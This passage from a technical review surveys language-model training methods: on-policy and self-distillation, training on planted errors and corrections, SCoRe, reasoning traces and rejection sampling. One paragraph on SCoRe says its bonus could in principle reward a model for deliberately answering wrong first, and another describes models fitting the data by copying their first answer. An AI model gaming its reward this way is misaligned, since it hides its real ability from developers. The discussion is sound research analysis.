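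Stored rollouts failed on a harder task, answering questions through several rounds of searching. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on this task in *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*. The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, averaged over five test sets, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

| Training | Score | GPU-hours |
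|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's searches | 45.2 | not reported |
| Then distillation on fresh rollouts | 48.4 | 146.0 |
| Then Lightning OPD | 42.1 | 13.6 |
| Then DistOPD, which stores more of the teacher's probabilities | 49.5 | 13.8 |

Lightning OPD left the student worse than before. Sun and colleagues say a likely cause is that only one token is stored at each position. Suppose the stored rollout continues with "17" after "17 × 20 = 360,", and the student gives that token a probability of 0.9 while the teacher gives it 0.2. Training pushes the student's probability down to 0.2, but the loss is the same whether the other 0.8 goes to "no" or to nonsense. With fresh rollouts, nonsense would soon appear in the student's text and receive a penalty.

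The student's next-token distributions became flatter during training, as this explanation predicts, but Sun and colleagues do not prove that the flattening caused the lower scores. The problem was also larger in search, where the teacher gave 27% of the stored tokens a much lower probability than the student did, compared with 13% in mathematics. DistOPD avoids the problem by storing the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, plus a single probability for all the rest.

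Liao and colleagues' method, prefix replay, removes the student's rollouts almost entirely. It starts from recordings of a teacher using tools. The student takes over at one step, writes its own next action, and learns from the teacher's probabilities for the tokens of that action. The software never executes the action, so training makes no tool calls. Each rollout was at least four times faster, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary on-policy distillation on search tasks and on mathematics with a programming tool.

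These results are encouraging for reducing computation but provide little evidence about recovery from errors. Everything before the replayed step comes from the teacher, so the student never has to continue after its own earlier mistakes. It can learn to repair an error only within a single action, or where the recording contains one of the teacher's errors.

Ordinary documents can also supply the opening of a rollout. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, cut a billion-token collection of mathematical text at points where the next token was hard to predict. The student continued the text from each point for up to 512 tokens, and a teacher scored the continuation. This distillation improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base on two mathematics tests, while next-token training on the same collection made it considerably worse. The comparison gives distillation an advantage, though,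 because next-token training had no teacher.

### A model as its own teacher

A separate teacher is unnecessary if extra information can turn the student into one. In the method that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student sees only the problem, while the teacher, a copy of the same model, also sees a reference solution $y^\star$. The student writes a response $\hat y$, and training reduces the divergence between the two at every position:

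$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y^\star,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the teacher's parameters, which stay fixed during training, and $D$ can be the forward KL, the reverse KL or a mixture. The method relies on a solution being easier to follow than to find. For example, a model that has just read "17 × 20 = 340" will give 360 a very low probability, even if it often makes that mistake unaided.

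With Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, self-distillation roughly matched GRPO while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. Much of the reduction came from shorter rollouts. The student could learn from the first 1,024 tokens of a response, whereas GRPO allowed up to 16,384 so that the response could reach an answer.

In a later study, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the gains hard to reproduce. When they applied the method to three Qwen3 models in thinking mode, average accuracy on four sets of competition problems fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, and responses grew 18% longer. More training generally made the results worse. Some models improved slightly, but only with short rollouts.

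One setting seemed to work better, in which the student wrote without thinking and the teacher scored its text in thinking mode. Accuracy rose to 56.2% in a test with thinking switched on. It was still 55.4% when Li, Xue and colleagues removed the reference solution, so most of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode rather than the solution.

The extra information may also change how the student writes. A teacher that has seen the solution needs less checking to reach the answer, so it may give lower probabilities to expressions of doubt and corrections such as "no, 17 × 2 = 34". Li, Xue and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which detailed extra information suppressed expressions of uncertainty and may have made models generalise less well. But the extra information also makes the teacher better able to detect that 360 is wrong. Nobody has yet measured which effect matters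 more for recovery.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the model. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the company score to 41%. Distillation restored most of the instruction following that RL had helped to train, without using a reward.

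### Feedback on text the teacher would never write

DAgger assumes an expert that can supply the right action in any state the learner reaches. A language model may not be such an expert, because it was trained mostly on text written by itself or by people, and that text includes few long, confused responses like those of a weaker model.

Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this by cutting off long student responses at different points and having the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. The responses were all longer than 16,000 tokens and probably came from problems the student found difficult, so the decline may be less steep for ordinary responses.

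If a teacher model cannot continue a flawed response to a correct answer, its probabilities for the next token are unlikely to be a useful training signal. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed could make this worse, because after a long run of errors the teacher's probabilities may only reflect how such a text usually continues. A reward based on checking the final answer avoids this problem because it does not depend on the teacher's probabilities.

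Liao and colleagues express the problem as a trade-off. For each step of an agent's task, they limit the difference between the training loss and an ideal loss by two terms:

$$2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(d_{\text{student}},\rho)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\epsilon_T(s)\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of training prefixes, $d_{\text{student}}$ is the distribution of prefixes the student would produce, TV is the total-variation distance between them, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The last term is the teacher's average error on the training prefixes. Using the student's prefixes makes the first term zero but can make the second large, while using the teacher's prefixes does the opposite.

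In tests of different positions in a response, early tokens were the most useful for training. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on only the first 30% of each response did as well as one trained on whole responses, while a student trained on the last 30% learned almost nothing. Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results with responses of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable late in the run. With the 15,000-token limit, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its responses and then at earlier and earlier positions.

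Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, offer a different explanation, that a student learns mostly the same things from later tokens as from earlier ones. They divided the first 4,096 tokens of stored responses into four blocks and trained a student on one block at a time. Training on the last block closed 92% of the gap between student and teacher on that block, so the student could learn from its tokens. It also closed 54% of the gap on the first block, which the student had not trained on. Test accuracy was still lower after training on the last block (52.6%) than on the first (56.5%).

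The two explanations may apply to different cases. Yao and colleagues used a teacher made by training the student itself with RL, and looked only at the first 4,096 tokens. The student that learned almost nothing from the last 30% had 0.6 billion parameters and a much larger teacher, so its text was probably less like what its teacher would generate.

Either way, developers can save compute by shortening rollouts. Yao and colleagues chose a random, usually short, length for each batch and got slightly better results in mathematics with about 45% of the usual compute per update. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* instead reduces each token's weight according to how much the two models have disagreed earlier in the response. After ten steps, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.4% to 49.3%, but the advantage was only 1.7 points by the end of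 training.

These remedies work against the original purpose of training on the student's text. Prefixes where the student has already gone wrong tend to come late in a response and follow disagreements with the teacher, so the remedies give them less weight. A student can score better on average and still get little training in recovering from serious mistakes.

Letting the teacher write a few tokens may help more. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that training on one next token at a time collapsed, but training succeeded when the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's prefixes and the student learned them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Each continuation can show a whole correction, such as "no, 17 × 2 = 34, so 340", but generating it takes more compute than scoring existing text.

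The same paper explains how a student can outperform its teacher. A teacher may be able to repair a certain mistake but also tend to choose poor approaches. The student learns the repairs on its own prefixes without necessarily learning to choose those approaches.

### Where the teacher's ability comes from

A higher-scoring model is not always a better teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses. The student gained nothing from the first, a 7-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training. The second teacher was the student itself after further RL. It scored slightly lower than the first, but the student closed more than 80% of the gap between its original score and this teacher's.

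A reverse experiment used the RL-trained model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. Distillation removed everything RL had added. The 7-billion-parameter teacher had the same effect, even though it scored higher than the student. The two teachers evidently gave very similar next-token probabilities on the student's text, and neither could pass on gains from RL that it lacked.

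Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, turn this into a rule for developers who have few problems with checkable answers. Developers should use those problems for RL on a large teacher, which succeeds often enough to learn from a sparse reward, and then transfer what the teacher learned to the small model through a per-token loss. The results below are for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a verifiable reward.

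| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher before its RL | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from the teacher after its RL | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| The same, without the first stage on the teacher's text | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, without the second stage on the student's text | 76.0% | 22.4% |

Distillation beat direct RL only when the teacher had itself been trained with RL. The result was the same for a Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher. Both stages of distillation helped. The first uses the forward KL on the teacher's responses, which brings the student close enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. The second uses the reverse KL on the student's own responses.

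RL on the student became more useful after distillation. In another experiment, Sang and colleagues used half of the problems for the teacher and the distillation, then the other half for GRPO on the student. GRPO raised the student's MATH-500 score from 75.4% to 78.5%, slightly below the 79.3% from using all the problems on the teacher. The rule saves checkable problems but not necessarily compute, since each token of RL takes nearly five times as much compute for the larger model. The extra compute is easier to justify if many students are distilled from one teacher.

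A developer who has the strongest model in every field has no better model to copy, but can use RL to train a separate specialist for each field and then distil them all into one student. The developers of MiMo and DeepSeek-V4 do this. The distillation needs few prompts. Fu and colleagues matched the results of full training with only 16 varied prompts per field. Training the specialists uses most of the rollouts and all of the rewards.

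## Can written examples of mistakes and corrections teach recovery without RL?

Ordinary demonstrations contain no mistakes, but a developer can add some. A recovery example is a training text that contains an error, a remark that points it out, and a correction. Training on it uses the ordinary next-token loss, with no reward and no rollouts. Models learn from such examples to correct similar errors, but they are much worse at correcting errors in their own reasoning. The most useful examples so far come from models that developers had trained with RL.

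### Building a recovery example

The starting point is a correct demonstration, such as "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". The developer chooses a step, cuts the text there and inserts a wrong version of it. A program can make the error by changing a digit, or the developer can take one from a wrong answer that a model has sampled. Next come a few words that recognise the error, then the correct step and the rest of the solution:

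> 17 × 20 = 360. No, 17 × 2 = 34, so 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408.

The developer then has to decide whether the model should learn to write the 360. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the wrong tokens and 1 for all others. A masked token stays in the prefix, so the model still reads the 360 when it learns to write "No".

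Suppose that 20% of the examples in a dataset contain this error and the rest go straight to 340. A model that fits the data perfectly would then have these probabilities:

| | Masked loss | Unmasked loss |
|---|---|---|
| 340 after "17 × 20 =" | 100% | 80% |
| 360 after "17 × 20 =" | 0% | 20% |
| "No" after "17 × 20 = 360." | 100% | 100% |

Both models learn the correction, but the unmasked one also learns to make the mistake as often as it appears in the data. How much this matters depends on how the model generates text. If it always picks the most likely token, it writes 340 every time, even if half of the examples contain an error, as long as the errors vary. If the errors are spread evenly over eight wrong numbers, each has a probability of about 6%, compared with 50% for 340.

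### Does the model learn to make mistakes?

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by pretraining models on program-generated, school-style word problems. Each solution works out one quantity after another, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. At the start of each sentence, the program inserted this mistake with a fixed probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back". All models trained on the same number of tokens, so adding more errors to the training data left room for fewer problems. The table gives average accuracy across all tests, which included problems longer than any in training.

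| Chance of an inserted error | Unmasked loss | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | not applicable |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

More errors in the training data made the models more accurate, and masking made little difference. On one set of the longest problems, accuracy rose from 78% with clean data to 94% with the highest error rate.

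The models also made far fewer errors than their training data contained. At an error rate of 20%, a training solution with 16 steps contains four inserted errors on average. A model trained on such data without masking went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. A model trained at a rate of 50% went back two to four times, and masking reduced this. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step usually remains the most likely continuation, so a model that favours its most likely tokens will produce it. RL rollouts are usually sampled from the model's full distribution, where an unmasked model would probably repeat more of the errors in its training data.

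Masking mattered more when recovery examples came after pretraining. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained only on clean solutions, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. With the smallest additions, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% without masking and to 90.5% with it. The best LoRA setting reached only 92.9%. Fine-tuning all the weights on as many tokens as the original pretraining used raised accuracy to 96.9%, but that amounts to pretraining the model again.

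Recognising an error was much easier to learn than correcting it. In a model pretrained on clean solutions, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. When the model had just chosen wrongly, the classifier detected the error only about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues let the model return to the previous sentence and sample again whenever a classifier detected an error. On one set of long problems, this raised accuracy from 78% to about 80%, while pretraining on recovery examples raised it to 95%.

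Resampling helps so little partly because many of the errors are systematic. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that, in many cases, the model's activations already represent a quantity as ready to compute when it isn't, sometimes before the model has written the first step of the solution. A new sample therefore starts from the same error.

Useful errors are hard to invent outside such an artificial world, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute. They took a quantity from later in the correct solution and inserted it too early as a "mistake", whether or not the model could already have computed it. When they did this at a rate of 10%, accuracy was 95.5%, almost as good as with real errors. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%. Many of these "errors" were steps the model could legitimately have taken, so it was being trained to reject good steps.

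### Deleting tokens and changing course

Ye and colleagues' marker leaves the wrong text in place, because a language model can normally only append tokens. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) removes that restriction by adding a backspace token. When the model generates this token, the software deletes the previous one, so the model can return to a prefix from the demonstrations.

To teach the model to use the new backspace token, the software inserts a wrong token into a demonstration with a small probability and follows it with a backspace. Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 questions about adding and subtracting in different number bases. They compared inserting random tokens from the whole vocabulary with inserting plausible wrong digits. With ordinary next-token training, only the wrong digits improved accuracy. A random word in the middle of a sum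 is easy to recognise as an error, but it doesn't resemble the mistakes the model would make.

The full method did better with both kinds of error. It replaces the next-token loss with one that also penalises the model for reaching prefixes that are not in the data. Computing this loss requires no reward, but it does require rollouts sampled from the model, though the software can reuse rollouts from earlier training steps.

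These samples seem important. In a test on web text, Cundy and Ermon used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text. The ordinary model scored 0.85, ordinary training with added backspace examples gave 0.84, and the full method scored 0.91. The arithmetic model also repaired errors that the researchers had put into its answers. In four examples they show, it deleted the wrong digits every time and reached the right answer in three.

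Recovery can also mean changing course after a bad beginning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) starts from the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal may therefore have learned little about how to recover once it has started a harmful answer. The paper's recovery examples contain a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, with the harmful opening provided as context.

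The training set had 256 such examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To protect the model's other abilities, the training also included ordinary instructions with the model's original responses. Afterwards, the model's next-token probabilities differed strongly from those of the base model well into a harmful answer, not just at its start. The model did slightly worse on a test of general helpfulness, where the share of its responses that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

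Human writers and the model are both unlikely to produce such disjointed texts, so RL would rarely reach these prefixes by sampling, but a developer can write them. The model may also already have much of what it needs to recognise them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and read the model's activations there. The longer a harmful answer had run, the more clearly the activations distinguished it from a harmless one.

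### Planted errors and the model's own

In the experiments so far, developers could describe the likely mistakes in advance. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether good imitations of a model's errors are enough to teach self-correction. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplying four-digit numbers and on small Sudoku puzzles. In 80% of the examples, the solution had no errors. The rest had one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss excluded the wrong steps.

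Wu and colleagues used a program to generate errors like those trained models had made, such as a forgotten carry. For 95% to 99% of the natural multiplication errors they checked, the program produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. Yet recovery examples improved multiplication by less than 5 points over training on clean solutions alone. On Sudoku, they improved two models by about 10 points and the third not at all.

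To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and had the trained models continue. Some errors came from the program and others from a copy of the same model trained on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | After a planted error | After a natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised the error | 83% | 20% |
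| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

When a model announced a mistake but failed to fix it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

A planted 360 and one the model writes itself are identical as text, so the difference must lie in the model. One plausible explanation is that the model assigns planted errors a low probability. If it would have written 340 with a probability of 97%, a planted 360 is unlikely, and the model can learn to flag any unlikely number. But when the model writes 360 itself, it often does so because its own calculation gives 360. It then assigns 360 a high probability, and recalculating gives 360 again.

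Giving the correction more weight in the loss doesn't help with this. In a position paper, Shen and colleagues propose emphasising "recovery tokens", the ones that bring a response back on course. But when Wu and colleagues gave the recognition and correction up to twice the normal weight, the results hardly changed. They didn't run RL for comparison, so the study shows that this kind of SFT failed, but not that RL would have succeeded with the same models.

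The gap isn't purely a lack of skill. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. For each model, Tsui calculated

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't start to.

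Tsui attributes this to the training data. In ordinary SFT datasets, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets of long reasoning by other models, the median response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 of these reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematical tests, although over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics. On one of these tests, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%.

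Tsui fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, which had failed for Ye and colleagues. Their model's training data contained no corrections before fine-tuning, whereas Llama was pretrained on a large part of the web. Fine-tuning may only have had to bring out behavior that Llama had already learned in pretraining.

However, these figures come from planted errors. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. For most natural errors, either the model could not correct the error or presenting it as a user's was not enough to prompt a correction.

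Larger models need less help recovering from planted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), two models with about 70 billion parameters and no advertised training in self-correction recovered from planted errors on MATH-500 about as well as the reasoning model QwQ. Every model tested except DeepSeek-R1 still lost accuracy when its reasoning contained a planted error.

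### Why SFT on a model's own corrections failed

The obvious remedy is to build recovery examples from the model's own errors. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions, then checked and revised them, and the researchers trained on the cases that ended with a correct answer.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that written examples of corrections are not enough. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition-style mathematics problems twice. Before the second attempt, they told the model that its first solution might contain an error, without revealing whether it did. They tested two SFT methods that used pairs of attempts from the original model. One kept only revisions that had turned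 a wrong answer into a right one, and the other matched wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right. Their own method, SCoRe, uses RL with a verifiable reward.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
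| The same, with right–right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on matched answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with right–right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When the original model revised its answers, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Training only on successful revisions made this worse, because the first answer was wrong in every example. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented most of the harmful changes but also most of the useful corrections. In the matched-answer version, the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

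Kumar and colleagues point out that the stored errors came from the original model, and training changes which errors the model makes. During SFT on matched answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own. The same thing happened with programming. SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that the model could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the SFT model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas with SCoRe it rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

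The model also learns to make no real change. Training on many of the stored pairs rewards small edits or none, and copying the first answer is an easy way to fit them. Fresh data do not solve this. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary RL to reward correct second attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, but only learning to correct itself helps with new mistakes.

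SCoRe avoids this in two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model still has errors to practise correcting. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(R_2-R_1)$ to the second attempt's reward, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Leaving out the first stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6. Replacing RL with SFT on successful revisions in the second stage also cut it to 2.2, and final accuracy dropped to 58.4%.

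The bonus could in principle encourage mistakes. Two right answers earn a total of 2 over both attempts, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1+\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, so a model that maximised this total would give a wrong answer first and then a right one. The trained model showed little sign of doing this. Its first attempts were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for a model trained with RL on single attempts.

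SCoRe's second attempts were only 2.6 points more accurate than the single-attempt model's first ones. The benefit was larger in programming, where the second attempt added 12.2 points. In both experiments, the model revised its answer after an explicit request, which is easier to trigger than noticing an error in the middle of a calculation.

### Reasoning traces that contain corrections

SFT on long reasoning traces has been much more successful, and the best-known traces come from RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly after pretraining, with no SFT. The reward checked only the final answer and the format. Over 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in total, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait"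 rose suddenly. Nobody had written examples of this behaviour for the fine-tuning, although the pretraining text must have contained some.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated RL with further SFT. The later RL also used learned reward models for general questions.

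DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output with SFT alone, using about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek reported that these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly with RL. The students also learned to correct themselves. Tsui found that two of the distilled Llama models had blind spots 84% smaller on average than comparable models without this training.

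R1 made the errors in these traces, so by the reasoning of Wu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, the students should have learned to correct only R1's errors. Scale and variety probably explain part of the difference. The form of the corrections may matter too. Wu and colleagues' examples replaced a wrong step with the right one but included no work that would reveal the mistake, so a model that had computed 360 would have nothing new to lead it to 340. A trace containing "17 × 2 = 34, so 340" shows a second way to do the calculation, which can expose an error whichever model made it. Reasoning traces also include checks of many correct steps, so the students learn when to leave an answer alone.

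Models learn the wording of corrections much more easily than they learn to correct mistakes. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on different numbers of correct R1 solutions to mathematics problems. After only 8,000 examples, the Qwen models appeared to reflect on their work in about 75% of responses, up from under 5%. But accuracy fell, from 50% to 45% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by three-quarters in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model.

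Luo and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors in longer responses. On simple arithmetic problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy fell by 30%. Models at this stage often wrote "wait" and restated the same equation without fixing it. More examples helped, especially in larger models. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 66% after 32,000 examples, with shorter responses than the 7-billion-parameter one. The Gemma model was still at 15% after 220,000 examples, down from 24% before any training.

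SFT on a small number of traces could hinder later RL with a verifiable reward, while SFT on a large number made RL faster and improved its final result. Written corrections can therefore prepare a model for RL as well as replace it, but training a small model on only a few may make its reasoning longer with few of the benefits of careful reasoning.

### Recovery examples for agents

Planted errors have worked in driving. Wu and colleagues describe a system by Goff and colleagues that learned to drive only from recordings of correct driving. On a real car, it drifted until it straddled the edge of the lane. Goff and colleagues then shifted the camera's position at random during training, used a simulator to generate the resulting view, and trained the system to steer back. Shifting the camera makes natural errors much easier to imitate, because a car half a metre off course has the same view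 of the road whether a program or its own steering put it there.

Some mistakes by software agents have this property. If an agent deletes a line from a program, the tests fail the same way as when a developer deletes the line on purpose. The developer can plant thousands of such faults and have a person or a stronger model repair them. But the developer can't make up the tool responses in an example, because they have to match what really happened. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong night, a recovery example needs the booking system's actual replies to the cancellation and the new booking. The developer therefore has to carry out the error in a test environment and record the repair from there, much as DAgger has an expert act in states that the learner reached.

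Other mistakes exist only in the agent's reasoning. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents often believed something false even though the record contained evidence against it. Such a belief looks right to the agent that formed it, so it is more like a miscalculated 360 than a drifting car. A planted belief might be easy to reject for the same reason that a planted number is. Recordings of the agent's own failed runs would contain the right kind of error, but each recording requires a rollout, and the agent's errors change as it learns.

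## Can filtered, reweighted or labelled data do the work of RL?

Written examples of recovering from errors go out of date because a model's errors change as it trains. To avoid this, a developer can have the model write fresh responses, then train it on the good ones with the ordinary next-token loss. On problems with checkable answers, this does almost as well as RL, but it still requires rollouts, which take more compute than any other part of RL. Methods that need less compute use fixed text and either change how much each token counts toward the loss or label the text as good or bad. They give the model little or no practice on its own mistakes.

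### Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker or reward model picks the best, and SFT trains the model on those. Researchers often call the repeated version expert iteration. In STaR, an early variant, the model writes one response per problem, and training restarts from the original model each round. For difficult problems, STaR puts the answer in the prompt and has the model write reasoning that leads to it, which provides training text even where the model never succeeds unaided.

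*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared rejection sampling with RL on mathematics, using a verifiable reward. GRPO and RAFT, the paper's name for repeated rejection sampling, used four responses per problem. RAFT++ adds the capped probability ratios that PPO uses to correct for slightly old rollouts. The figures are average accuracy on three tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
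|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished less than a point behind GRPO with both models, although it never trained on a wrong answer.

The same approach works with a learned reward. In *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model writes a batch of responses, typically 16, and a reward model selects the best. The model takes one training step and then samples again. The loss is

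$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SHF}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\tilde p$ spreads its probability evenly over the selected responses and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The first term is ordinary SFT on those responses. The second is a KL penalty, averaged over the starting model's samples instead of the current model's as in RLHF.

Mukobi and colleagues tried many settings for SuperHF and for RLHF with PPO. Reward rose during training in 85.4% of SuperHF runs but only 15.0% of PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. The resulting models did about equally well when GPT-4 judged their answers. This is good evidence that SuperHF is easier to set up, but a PPO baseline that fails so often may not show what RLHF can achieve. SuperHF also took longer to train.

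### Filtering as a policy gradient

These methods do so well because filtering is itself a simple form of RL. Let the reward $R$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $p$ be the model's success rate on a prompt. The policy gradient for that prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;R=1\big].$$

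The expectation on the right is the gradient of SFT on the model's own successful responses. Failures drop out because their reward is zero.

When a developer trains on every success, the factor $p$ gives easy prompts more influence. Keeping the same number of successes for each prompt removes the factor. Since $\nabla p/p=\nabla\log p$, training then maximises the logarithm of the success rate, which favours hard prompts. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, reports a score of 51.2 after training on all correct responses and 67.2 after training on at most five per prompt. It attributes the lower score to overfitting on easy examples.

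GRPO, by contrast, subtracts the group's average reward, which gives failures a negative weight. On average, subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the gradient, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=0$. In a small batch, however, the subtraction can change the gradient a lot.

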